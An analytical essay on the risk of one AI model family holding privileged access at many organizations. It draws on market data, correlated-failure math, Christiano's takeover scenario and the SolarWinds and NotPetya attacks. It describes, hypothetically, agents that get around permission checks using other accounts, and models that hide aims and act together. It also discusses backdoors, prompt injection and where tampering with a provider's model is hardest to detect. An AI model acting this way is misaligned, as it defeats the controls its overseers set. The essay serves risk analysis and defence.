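# When one AI model holds privileged access at many organizations

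## How one model comes to hold access at many organizations, and why that may matter

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other computer systems, such as changing a server's settings or opening an account for a new employee. To do this, it needs a login. Companies now give agents logins to their code, cloud accounts and business systems, and each company decides what its own agent may access. Few of these companies build the model their agents use. The rest rent one, or sometimes download it, mostly from the same few developers. One model can therefore operate with valid logins inside thousands of organizations that have little else in common.

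When an agent misbehaves because one firm configured it badly, the damage is usually limited to that firm, but a problem in the model itself may cause the same misbehavior at every firm that uses it, perhaps on the same day. It is an open question whether this would happen, since firms run different versions, set different tasks, limit permissions and keep other safeguards.

### One agent at one firm

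Suppose a software company with 400 employees wants an agent to handle routine changes to its production systems, the ones its customers use.

An organization starts by choosing a model. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to compute a continuation for any text it receives. Training sets the weights. Developers sell models in families. A family is a set of models from one developer that share a name and a base model or training lineage, as Anthropic's Claude models do. A version is one fixed set of weights, plus any instructions and filters the provider serves with it. Two customers of the same family may well run different versions.

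The company chooses a served model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud partner's machines. Customers reach it through an API, a programming interface. The company could instead have chosen an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control.

On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or, in some papers, the harness), gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. In this case, the scaffold starts each session with a page of instructions on how the company handles changes, followed by a list of the tools the agent may use.

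The agent then needs a credential to log in, which is whatever a system accepts as proof that a caller may enter, such as a password or a secret key. An administrator creates a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, and issues a key for it. She also sets the key's scope, which is the list of things it permits. The agent may change the configuration of any production service and write to the change log, but it may not access payroll.

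An engineer files a request to raise the memory limit on the billing service. The scaffold sends the request, the instructions and the list of tools to the provider's API. The API returns structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it. The scaffold checks that the tool is on its list, attaches the key and sends the command to the cloud platform. The platform confirms that the key is valid and its scope covers the change, then makes the change. The log records the change as made by the service account.

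The model's output determines what the key is used for, even though the model doesn't need access to the key itself. The platform verifies that the account is allowed to make a change but can't verify that the change is sensible. The same weights also produce output for every other customer using that version of the model.

The key in this example gives privileged access, meaning its holder can change systems, accounts or permissions, not just read data or do one narrow task. Anyone who stole the key or could steer the agent would have a foothold, which is access inside an organization's systems that can be used to take further actions.

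Wing Security, a vendor, described real agents of this sort from several departments in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. A human-resources agent grants and removes employees' access across identity systems, business applications and cloud platforms. A change-management agent approves requests and updates production settings, much like the invented one. A support agent looks up customers, checks their billing status and triggers repairs in backend systems. These agents log in with shared service accounts, API keys or OAuth grants (OAuth is a standard way for one application to act inside another without the user's password). The credentials often stay valid for a long time so that the agent can run without anyone present. Because one agent serves many people, administrators tend to give it more access than any one of those people has. Wing sells a product that finds such agents,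 so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but its account of how they get broad access is plausible. The human-resources agent deserves particular attention because an agent that can grant access can expand its own or someone else's.

### How few models, and how much access

The most current figures on model use come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software and publishes statistics on what its customers buy. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for an AI product in October 2026. Anthropic had 44.8% of all businesses on Ramp as customers, OpenAI had 40.6%, and SpaceXAI had 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) puts the overall share at more than half for September, but it uses Ramp's data,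 so it is not an independent check. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the data come from card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. These businesses are Ramp's customers, not a random sample of the economy.

Other counts differ on which company leads, but all show very few companies at the top. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by a venture capital firm that invests in AI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56% and found that 44% of large companies used Anthropic in production. It also cited a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, run by the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which covers only the financial-services company's own customers, found that platforms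 other than OpenAI and Anthropic took just over 2% of the spending on AI platforms that it could identify. All these publishers sell to or invest in technology companies, and their samples lean toward such companies.

Payment records probably understate the reach of the big model families. A firm that buys an application pays the application's maker, and the maker pays for the model, so a company can have a Claude or GPT agent in its systems without paying Anthropic or OpenAI directly. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that more than half of companies' AI spending in 2025 went to applications, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading suppliers of the models that power them.

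The figures also provide considerable evidence against a simple monoculture. Kharazian's shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% of firms, or about half of those that pay for AI, must pay both companies. Earlier in the year, Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. Ramp has changed its method during 2026, so better counting may account for part of the rise. One explanation Kharazian offered is that engineers prefer one model and the sales team another. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* adds that switching is getting easier for companies.

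If a firm buys models from two suppliers, a fault in one model family reaches only some of its agents, but the firm is exposed to faults in both families.

Businesses also split their use among models within each family. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the most capable models, such as Opus, Fable and Sol, accounted for 45% of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill, not login tokens), down from a peak of 53% in August. Cheaper models like GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet drove the growth in volume, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Only 6.4% of the businesses that spent on AI used open-source models, and Ramp thinks this figure is too high because it includes customers of routing services that also offer closed models.

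Counting the firms that use AI doesn't show how unequally they spend on it. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and those businesses are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm spends $16.32. The median firm is most likely buying chat subscriptions, with no agent that could change its systems. Engineering teams, who work with code and cloud accounts, make up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Agents with serious access are therefore probably concentrated in a much smaller and more uniform group of firms than all those that use AI.

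The fullest recent survey of what agents can access comes from 1Password, which sells password management and is building a broker for agents' credentials. It questioned 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 46% of the developers had agents running in production, and 40% granted agents persistent access, meaning the credential still works after the task ends. Of all respondents, 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organizations, agents reached data that no one had approved them to access. A third of the developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too many privileges.

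These figures are employees' estimates about their own employers, and the company that paid for them sells a remedy. They also measure something slightly different from privileged access. Persistence is about how long a credential lasts, and reaching sensitive data may mean only reading it. For example, an agent can hold a permanent credential for a read-only archive. Nobody appears to have published the fraction of organizations where an agent can alter systems or permissions, which would be the most useful figure.

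A further limit is that employees still seem to start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Stevens (2026) infers this in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* from Sunday's share of weekly token use, which would be roughly 14% if agents worked around the clock. It fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions (6.5%). If he is right, many firms have a person near enough to notice something odd. But working hours coincide across firms, and a supervised agent may still hold powerful credentials. The finding is much better evidence of how quickly someone would step in than of how many such credentials agents hold.

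### The argument

The worry about shared models runs as follows.

1. Many organizations each give an AI agent privileged access to their own systems. Each grant covers that one organization only.
2. Many of these agents run on the same model version, or on versions close enough to have the relevant properties in common.
3. Something in the model, or something done to it, can make an agent use its access harmfully.
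4. The conditions that bring this out can arise at many organizations at nearly the same time, so that the agents fail together before one organization's experience can warn the others.
5. Therefore a single cause can turn a large number of separate, individually modest grants into one large exposure.

The first two premises describe the market, and the figures above broadly support them, though "the same family" is a much weaker condition than "the same version". Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth. For example, a defect that appeared at random once in a million sessions would satisfy the third premise but not the fourth, and it would look like ordinary scattered accidents.

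The argument doesn't require the agents to communicate or have goals of their own. A thousand identical thermostats with the same sensor fault will all overheat their houses on the first cold night without coordinating.

Anthropic disclosed parts of this risk to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Its list of risks included models that gain access to third-party systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another passage, about systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Lawyers write such sections to leave nothing out, so the passages show that the company thinks the possibility is worth disclosing, but they contain no estimate of how likely it is.

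### Who, if anyone, intends the harm

A shared cause is anything common to many deployments that can make them fail together. When deployments share a model, the cause can be a disposition, flaw or compromise of that model. These differ in whether anyone intends harm.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A model acquires it in training, and every copy of that version has it. For example, the change-management agent might tend to get around obstacles, so that when a permission check blocks its task, it looks for another account that will let the change through. In this case, no outsider planned the behavior and the developer did not want it. Whether the model intends anything is a philosophical question, but its behavior is at least directed at a goal, and it may adapt when someone adds a new obstacle.

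When a model's behavior comes from a flaw, nobody intends it and it serves no goal. For example, a model version might misread one date format and delete current records instead of expired ones. It would do this wherever that format appears, and it would not try to hide it.

In a compromise, somebody deliberately tampers with the model or the service that delivers it. For example, they might plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. Unlike an accident, a compromise lets the attacker choose when to act.

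Prompt injection straddles these categories. It is text placed in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The outsider means harm but hasn't changed the model. Instead, he exploits a flaw the deployments share: they tend to treat text in a web page or an email as instructions. In a 1Password survey reported by Help Net Security, 47% of developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in such material.

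Intent matters here mostly because it affects timing. A flaw causes damage when the right input arrives, which may be on a different day at each firm. If the input is a date, or a change that the provider pushes to all customers at once, it reaches every firm at the same time. An attacker can also arrange this deliberately. Whether a disposition in the model appears at many firms at once depends on whether the circumstances that trigger it are local or shared.

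A model's dispositions and flaws may also persist in later versions. Anthropic uses its models to help develop their successors and, according to CBS News, has warned that models could reproduce flaws in later models in a way "difficult to detect or remediate". If this happens, upgrading to a new version offers less protection than one would expect.

### Ten failures a year, in two different ways

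Failures that happen together can matter even if the total number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 firms each have an agent with privileged access, and each firm independently has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 firms fail each year. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so nearly all years have between 4 and 16 failures. The probability of 30 or more failures in a year is below one in a million. For 100 or more it is below one in 10⁶⁰, so a year with hundreds of failures is practically impossible.

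If one cause replaces the thousand separate ones, and it has a 1% chance each year of making all 1,000 firms fail, the average is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 failures a year. But no firms fail in 99 years out of 100, and all of them fail in the remaining year, so the standard deviation rises to 99.5.

Real deployments lie somewhere between these extremes. Write *n* for the number of firms, *p* for each firm's yearly chance of failure and *ρ* for the correlation between the failures of any two firms, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The variance of the yearly total is

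*n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*].

The factor *n* − 1 means that with many firms a small correlation goes a long way. At *ρ* = 0.01, which would be hard to notice by comparing two firms, the standard deviation already rises from 3.1 to 10.4. At *ρ* = 0.1 it is 31.6. (How strongly the errors of different models correlate is something researchers have measured.)

A single firm's risk is 1% a year in all of these worlds, so even a careful risk assessment at that firm can't tell them apart. The difference affects those who have to deal with the total across firms, such as incident responders whom all the victims call in the same week, insurers, and members of the public who rely on several of the victims at once. A firm that switched to a less common model to reduce this shared risk would bear the cost of switching, but most of the benefit would go to others.

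Past experience is also a poor guide to the risk. If each of 1,000 firms had a 1% chance of failure each year and failures were independent, a year with none would occur about once in 23,000 years, so one such year would be strong evidence that the true risk is below 1%. If all the failures had a single shared cause, ten years in a row without one would have a probability of about 90%, so even that record would be very weak evidence of a lower risk.

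### The five shares

In the example of the shared cause every firm failed. That was a simplification, and a large one. To get from "many organizations use this model" to "this many are exposed at once", one has to multiply by five fractions, the five shares:

- the share of organizations that use the model family;
- among those, the share that grant it privileged access;
- among those, the share that run the affected version;
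- among those, the share where the harmful behaviour appears despite the particular scaffold and task;
- among those, the share where nothing outside the model stops it.

Here is a worked case. All the inputs are invented and serve only to show the method. It starts from 250,000 organizations.

| Share | Invented value | Organizations left |
|---|---|---|
| Use the family | 0.4 | 100,000 |
| Grant it privileged access | 0.3 | 30,000 |
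| Run the affected version | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| Show the behaviour despite scaffold and task | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Have nothing outside the model that stops it | 0.2 | 300 |

Starting from the second row, the product is 100,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 300. A headline about 100,000 organizations that depend on one model would overstate the simultaneous damage by a factor of more than 300. Still, it would be serious if 300 organizations lost control of a production system on the same day, and some of them may have many customers of their own.

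Because the shares are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. If every version in the family had inherited the defect, the third share would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the result from 300 to 3,000. If firms required a second person to approve each risky change, and this cut the last share from 0.2 to 0.02, the result would fall from 300 to 30.

Each share applies only to the organizations left by the line above, so filling in each line with an average for the whole market can give a badly wrong result. Firms that give agents wide powers over cloud accounts are probably heavy users with large engineering teams, and may well favour the newest and most capable version. If so, for a defect in that version, the third share would be higher among these firms than in the whole market. The fifth share could be lower than average if the firms that take the most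 risk also have the best security staff. Nobody has published data that would settle either point.

There are decent figures for the first share, at least for American businesses. The only data on the second come from surveys like 1Password's, which measure related things. Data on spending by model tier give a rough idea of the third. No market survey covers the last two, so the evidence has to come from experiments and records of actual incidents. For instance, researchers have put one model into different scaffolds to see how much its behaviour changes.

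### Where the idea comes from

The fear that automated systems might fail together is older than today's agents. An influential statement of it is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Christiano remarked that none of the concerns in it were new.

In Christiano's essay, training searches through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might aim at gaining influence, and a system with that aim would also score well, because systems have to perform well to be deployed. Early on, such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless, and society would come to rely on them more and more. Eventually, Christiano wrote, people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems would then have more to gain from what follows a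 catastrophe than from cooperating. He expected the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock and make the disturbance worse. More systems would then face conditions unlike those of their training and fail in turn.

In Christiano's cascade, one failure helps to bring about the next, and the systems could all come from different developers. This differs somewhat from the numbered argument, where the failures share a cause and none has to trigger another. Both mechanisms produce failures that cluster, and both could operate at once.

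The strongest objection to the essay came from a reader in the comments. The reader argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and keep the world stable. By analogy, every head of government could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover from that either, but this possibility doesn't make it likely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and bind themselves to a deal.

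Another participant answered that catastrophe might be the faster or surer route to more influence, for instance if the systems expected humans to take back the influence they had lost. The participant also pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power in the same period with little agreement among them. On this view, world leaders refrain today because they see nothing to gain. The objector then narrowed the question to whether a group of systems that would benefit from a catastrophe can coordinate while others oppose them. That looks difficult if each system has about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country.

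For the agents of 2026, the objection has force against only one of the three shared causes, a shared disposition. An agent with a key to one firm's cloud account is far below even the company level, and if harm required agents at many firms to weigh their prospects and join forces, there would be good reason to doubt it. But a flaw can cause harm without any agent weighing its prospects, and an attacker who has compromised a model coordinates all its copies. Even a disposition may need less coordination than the analogy with world leaders suggests, because world leaders are different people, while copies of one version tend to respond alike in similar circumstances without any agreement.

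Alignment researchers later called this likeness between deployed systems homogeneity and explained it economically. Training an advanced model costs vastly more than running it, so whoever has trained one can run many copies, and most organizations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival. Competitors will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each generation of models to help build the next, so later models will inherit properties from earlier ones. If all this holds, deployed systems will be aligned to about the same degree. A defect that testing missed in the first of them would be present nearly everywhere, and there might be no small early failure to give warning, because systems that share a hidden aim could all wait for the same good moment to act on it.

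Judging by spending data, much of the economic half of the argument has come true. Critics object most to the next step, the claim that the systems will be equally aligned. They argue that systems can share an algorithm but differ in fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular job, and that alignment depends heavily on this last stage. Any claim that systems are homogeneous should therefore specify in what respect. Defenders answer that fine-tuning or a well-written prompt only directs a sufficiently general model to the right task, without changing its underlying aims.

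Neither side could settle this by argument, and the answer may differ from case to case. The critics' point is somewhat weaker for customers of one served version, since they run the same weights and differ mainly in scaffold and task. This is the fourth share, which can lie anywhere between zero and one. The point keeps its strength for customers of different versions in one family, and is stronger still for customers of different families.

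The claim about missing warnings is weaker. Critics listed several ways a warning could come even if all systems were alike. A system might attempt a deception it lacks the skill to carry out, or act too early because it is about to be replaced, or a researcher might demonstrate the problem in a laboratory. Similarity between systems clearly reduces only one source of warning, which is a differently trained AI exposing the fault. At least half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so many firms have a second model that could do this checking, but they may use the two models in different departments without having either check the other's work.

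## SolarWinds 2020: a compromised software update that reached thousands of customers

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor and manage their networks. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected updates from Orion's maker, the Texas software company SolarWinds. The attack did not involve an AI model, but it is a well-documented example of tampering at one supplier that opened a way into thousands of organizations at once, as a compromised model might. Like a privileged AI agent, Orion had wide access to its customers' networks, which they gave it so that it could do its job.

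### How the backdoor got into the update

The attackers spent more than a year inside SolarWinds' network before they reached a customer. They entered it as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Investigators never determined how they got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three possibilities: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a deceptive message to an employee. In October 2019 the attackers tested whether code they inserted would appear in the finished product.

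A build system turns the source code that programmers write into the program that customers install. The attackers tampered with SolarWinds' build system and left the stored source code unchanged, so a review of that code would not have revealed the backdoor. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that worked on the investigation, describes the attackers' tool, which checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. When one had, the tool replaced a single source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked that the file was the one it expected, because a failed build would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause.

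SolarWinds then signed the backdoored file, as it signed its other updates. To sign a file, the company computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the signature against the file. If the check succeeds, someone with the company's private key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't prove that the file is harmless or that it matches the source code the company meant to build. The attackers made their change before SolarWinds signed the file, so its signature was valid.

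FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature to March 24, 2020. SolarWinds offered the compromised updates from late March until early June, and careful administrators installed them because prompt updating is standard security advice. At a February 2021 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Senator Marco Rubio called this the most insidious part of the operation (*Open Hearing*, 2022).

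### How the attackers picked their targets, and how one of them noticed

The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation. Then it looked up an internet address under a domain that the attackers controlled. FireEye found that the address contained an encoded form of the customer's network name, so the attackers could see who had installed the update. Some of their replies switched the backdoor off permanently, and others pointed it to a second server, from which they could send it commands.

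The attackers used the backdoor to install a separate remote-control tool at the organizations they wanted to target. They worked hard to keep the tool separate from the backdoor, so that a victim who found the tool wouldn't be led back to Orion. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, and that manual work inside the victims' networks probably began in May. In June they removed their code from SolarWinds' build system, possibly because they already had enough interesting targets.

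One of those targets was FireEye, a security company that investigates break-ins. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that more than 100 employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the software on a SolarWinds server. The update held 18,000 files, and the team had to review over a million lines of machine-level code. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day, nearly nine months after the signing.

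FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy activated an off switch in the backdoor, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a victim's network. At FireEye, the intruders had begun by stealing credentials, which let them log in as employees without needing Orion. The US government told its agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products, and compromised agencies then had to get an independent review confirming that the intruders were gone. Some agencies had not finished that review three months after the discovery, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021).

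### From 33,000 customers to about 100 victims

Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* reported at the time that SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 Orion customers. Of these, up to 18,000 had downloaded a tainted version. SolarWinds explains that this figure counts downloads, though many news stories gave it as the number of victims and it is often given as the number of installations. It includes customers who never installed the update or who installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone. FBI testimony published by the Department of Justice refers to "more than 16,000" affected customers, and Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the number was over 17,000. Nobody seems to have published an exact count of installations.

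In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, the White House's cybersecurity adviser, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that had been hacked (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, Associated Press). SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update. The two figures differ in scope because the attackers also entered some organizations by other routes, such as trying passwords stolen elsewhere. Senator Mark Warner cited a press report that as many as 30% of the victims were hacked by these other routes. If so, about 76 of Neuberger's 109 were hacked through Orion, which fits SolarWinds' estimate. That would be roughly 0.4% of the downloads.

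The attackers had access to perhaps two hundred times as many organizations as they went on to compromise. Neuberger said, in remarks quoted by HSToday, that "the scale of potential access far exceeded the number of known compromises".

In the worked example of the five shares, differences in versions, scaffolds and safeguards reduced the count from 100,000 organizations to 300. In the SolarWinds attack, much of the reduction came from the attackers' choice of targets. They left alone many customers who had the compromised version and no defence that would have stopped the backdoor. For a deliberate compromise, the five shares therefore give an upper limit on what attackers could do, and the actual damage also depends on what they want.

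### Why they stopped at about 100

The attackers were spies, and most of the 18,000 customers that received the update were of no use to them. The *Joint Statement* (2021) from the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA, the US agencies in charge of the response, described the operation as intelligence gathering. Mandia said that the intruders went after specific people and documents, as though they were working from a list.

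The attackers also had a limited number of people. Microsoft found that they prepared a different tool for each machine, with its own file names, settings and control server, so that one victim's discoveries would not help another. The tools arrived between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, which looks like a working day. According to Mandia's account in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, the attackers were active on FireEye's network for three hours one day and then, after a week's gap, for a couple of hours more. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that his company believed at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. This is a rough guess based on the engineering Microsoft had seen. Microsoft also had some reason to stress how formidable the attackers were, because they had stolen from its customers.

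Finally, the attackers wanted to stay hidden, and each additional victim made discovery more likely. FireEye's single alert exposed the whole operation. Suppose each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing. With 100 victims, the chance that none of them notices is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 victims, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To get back to 37% with ten times as many victims, the attackers would have to make each intrusion about ten times less likely to be noticed, cutting the chance from 1% to 0.1%.

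### Whether AI labour would remove the limit

AI systems could plausibly do much of the work that kept the SolarWinds attackers busy. Making a slightly different tool for each machine is repetitive programming, and sorting stolen email is mostly reading. Some direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

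The report is one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and 30 organizations is far fewer than 18,000. The errors are also weak evidence about later models, which are considerably better at this kind of task. Still, the report makes it hard to argue that operations like SolarWinds will always need hundreds of skilled people.

Cheap labour does much less to reduce the need for secrecy. It lets a spy agency work on 1,000 victims instead of 100, but the calculation above still applies unless the AI is also much harder to detect than a careful human operator. A clumsy AI would make things worse for the attackers. An espionage campaign would therefore probably have more simultaneous victims, but they wouldn't include everyone with the backdoor.

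However, a compromised model differs from an attacker with AI assistants. At SolarWinds, the backdoor provided access, but people still had to search the networks and decide what to take. An agent that runs inside a company already reads its email and can identify the systems that matter, because the company uses it for that work. An attacker who tampered with the model's weights could therefore gain both access and labour, using computing time that the victim pays for. How well this would work depends on how reliably an attacker can plant complicated behaviour in a model.

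### NotPetya: an attack with no need to choose

Smith told the senators that SolarWinds had no clear precedent, but added that "we've seen this done in Ukraine". He presumably meant NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military intelligence released on June 27, 2017.

The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. They used the program's updates to install a backdoor on customers' machines, then delivered NotPetya through it. NotPetya scrambled a computer's disk and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no workable way to restore the data. It also copied itself to other machines on the same network, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it found on infected machines. Multinationals with an office in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk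 and the drug maker Merck, lost systems around the world within hours. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

None of the limits on the SolarWinds attackers applied to NotPetya. The NotPetya attackers had no list of interesting targets, although their backdoor collected each firm's official identification number, which would have let them choose. The attack needed no manual work for each victim. The attackers also didn't need to avoid discovery, since the damage was obvious.

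Both cases began with a backdoor in a trusted supplier's update. The SolarWinds attackers quietly stole from about 100 organizations, while the other attack wrecked computers at every firm the software could reach. GAO concluded that the SolarWinds attackers could also have carried out "far more destructive operations" with the access they had. Rubio agreed that a disruptive operation on this scale could have caused mass chaos, but warned his colleagues not to treat SolarWinds as one. He was right about 2020, but the next attackers may want something else. For judging the exposure that a shared supplier creates, the 18,000 customers that received the update are therefore at least as relevant as the 100 that had data stolen.

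### The update chain of a model provider

A provider of served models also has a series of steps between its staff and its customers, and someone could tamper with any step.

| Step | Closest thing at SolarWinds | Who can change it | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source code | The developer's staff, data suppliers, and anyone whose web pages the developer collects | Very little, as developers publish few details |
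| Weights | The finished program | Anyone who can write to the training system or to the store of finished weights | For a served model, only how it behaves |
| Provider instructions and filters | Default settings | Provider staff who can edit them | The wording, if the provider publishes it, but not whether it is the wording in use |
| Serving code | None, as Orion ran on customers' own machines | Engineers at the provider or its cloud partner | Speed, errors and behaviour |
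| Version name | The version number on the download page | The provider | The name that the API returns |

Outsiders can influence only the training data, by publishing text that the developer later collects. Researchers have measured how much text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. Changing the weights after training requires access to the provider's systems, as the SolarWinds attackers needed access to the build system. Instructions and filters are the easiest to change, because an edit to a page of text requires no retraining and can take effect for every customer within minutes.

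Providers commonly offer a model under a dated name, which is supposed to stay fixed, and under a general name, which they point to newer weights from time to time. A company that uses the general name can therefore get a different model without having changed anything. Using the dated name prevents this, as long as the provider keeps the weights behind it fixed. It doesn't protect against tampering, because the customer sends only a name and the provider's computers select the weights to run. Someone who controlled those computers could change the weights and keep the name.

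A customer of a served model can verify less about the software it relies on than a SolarWinds customer could. When a program connects to a provider's API, it checks a certificate, which shows that it has reached the provider's servers but not what runs on them. Orion customers had the file itself, so FireEye could take it apart and other customers could then compare their copies with the compromised one. Customers of an open-weight model also have a file and can check its fingerprint against the published one, but a match, like the signature on Orion, shows only that the file is the one the publisher released.

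### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The largest difference is that the Orion backdoor worked the same way on every machine that met its conditions, whereas altered model weights only make certain actions more likely. The backdoor was ordinary code that stayed dormant for a programmed interval and then carried out commands from a fixed list. A tampered model can take an action only where the scaffold provides the tools for it. Tampering that makes a model likely to create a new administrator account will do nothing at a firm whose agent only drafts emails, and it may fail at another firm because the instructions differ from those the attackers expected.

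This makes a compromised model less useful than a software implant, particularly for spies. Each failed attempt leaves something the customer could notice, and the attackers can't test against thousands of scaffolds they have never seen. But unreliable behaviour can still be dangerous over enough sessions. Suppose the harmful action occurs in 2% of sessions, and a firm runs 200 sessions a month. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in a month is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. An attacker who wants disruption, as in Ukraine, may not care which session it happens in.

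Tampering would also be harder to find in an AI model than it was in SolarWinds' software. FireEye's investigators could read the code, slowly, and determine with certainty what it did. No method comes close to working out from a model's weights everything it will do under every condition. A provider can test the model, but behaviour that depends on a rare trigger may well never appear in the tests.

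After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. Model developers could copy only part of this approach. They are not going to train a leading model three times to compare the results, which would probably differ anyway because large training runs are hard to repeat exactly. The steps after training are easier to protect. A provider can record the fingerprint of the weights it tested and have every server check it before loading them. This would catch someone who swapped the weights after testing, but it would miss behaviour that entered through the training data, because the weights would already be compromised when the provider recorded the fingerprint.

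A served AI model also reaches customers differently from the Orion update. Orion customers had to install the update, and thousands never received it or never let it connect. A served model has no installation step, so a change made by the provider, or by an intruder in its place, reaches every customer of that version as soon as the servers load it. The provider can reverse the change just as quickly, without asking 18,000 customers to do anything. It also handles every request, so it has a chance to notice that agents at many firms have started doing the same strange thing. SolarWinds had no such view into its customers' networks. But reversing the change wouldn't undo what the agents had already done, and any accounts or stolen credentials that intruders had gained would remain usable, as they did after FireEye activated the off switch.

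### Incidents and commitments at model providers

There is no publicly known case of an outsider reaching a major provider's customers by altering its model's weights, but there have been incidents at other steps of the chain. On May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI changed the instructions of the Grok chatbot on X without authorization, and the bot began to bring up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock. The bot mostly wrote posts, so the damage was embarrassment. The same kind of edit to the instructions of agents with privileged access could do much more harm, and it requires neither training the model nor knowing its weights.

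Serving code can change a model's behaviour too. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse while the weights stayed the same. The bugs were accidental, like the faulty updates to CrowdStrike's software in 2024 and to GPT-4o in 2025. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic had traced all three, and they could not tell from outside whether the company had changed the model, the serving code or nothing at all. A subtle, deliberate change might go untraced for longer.

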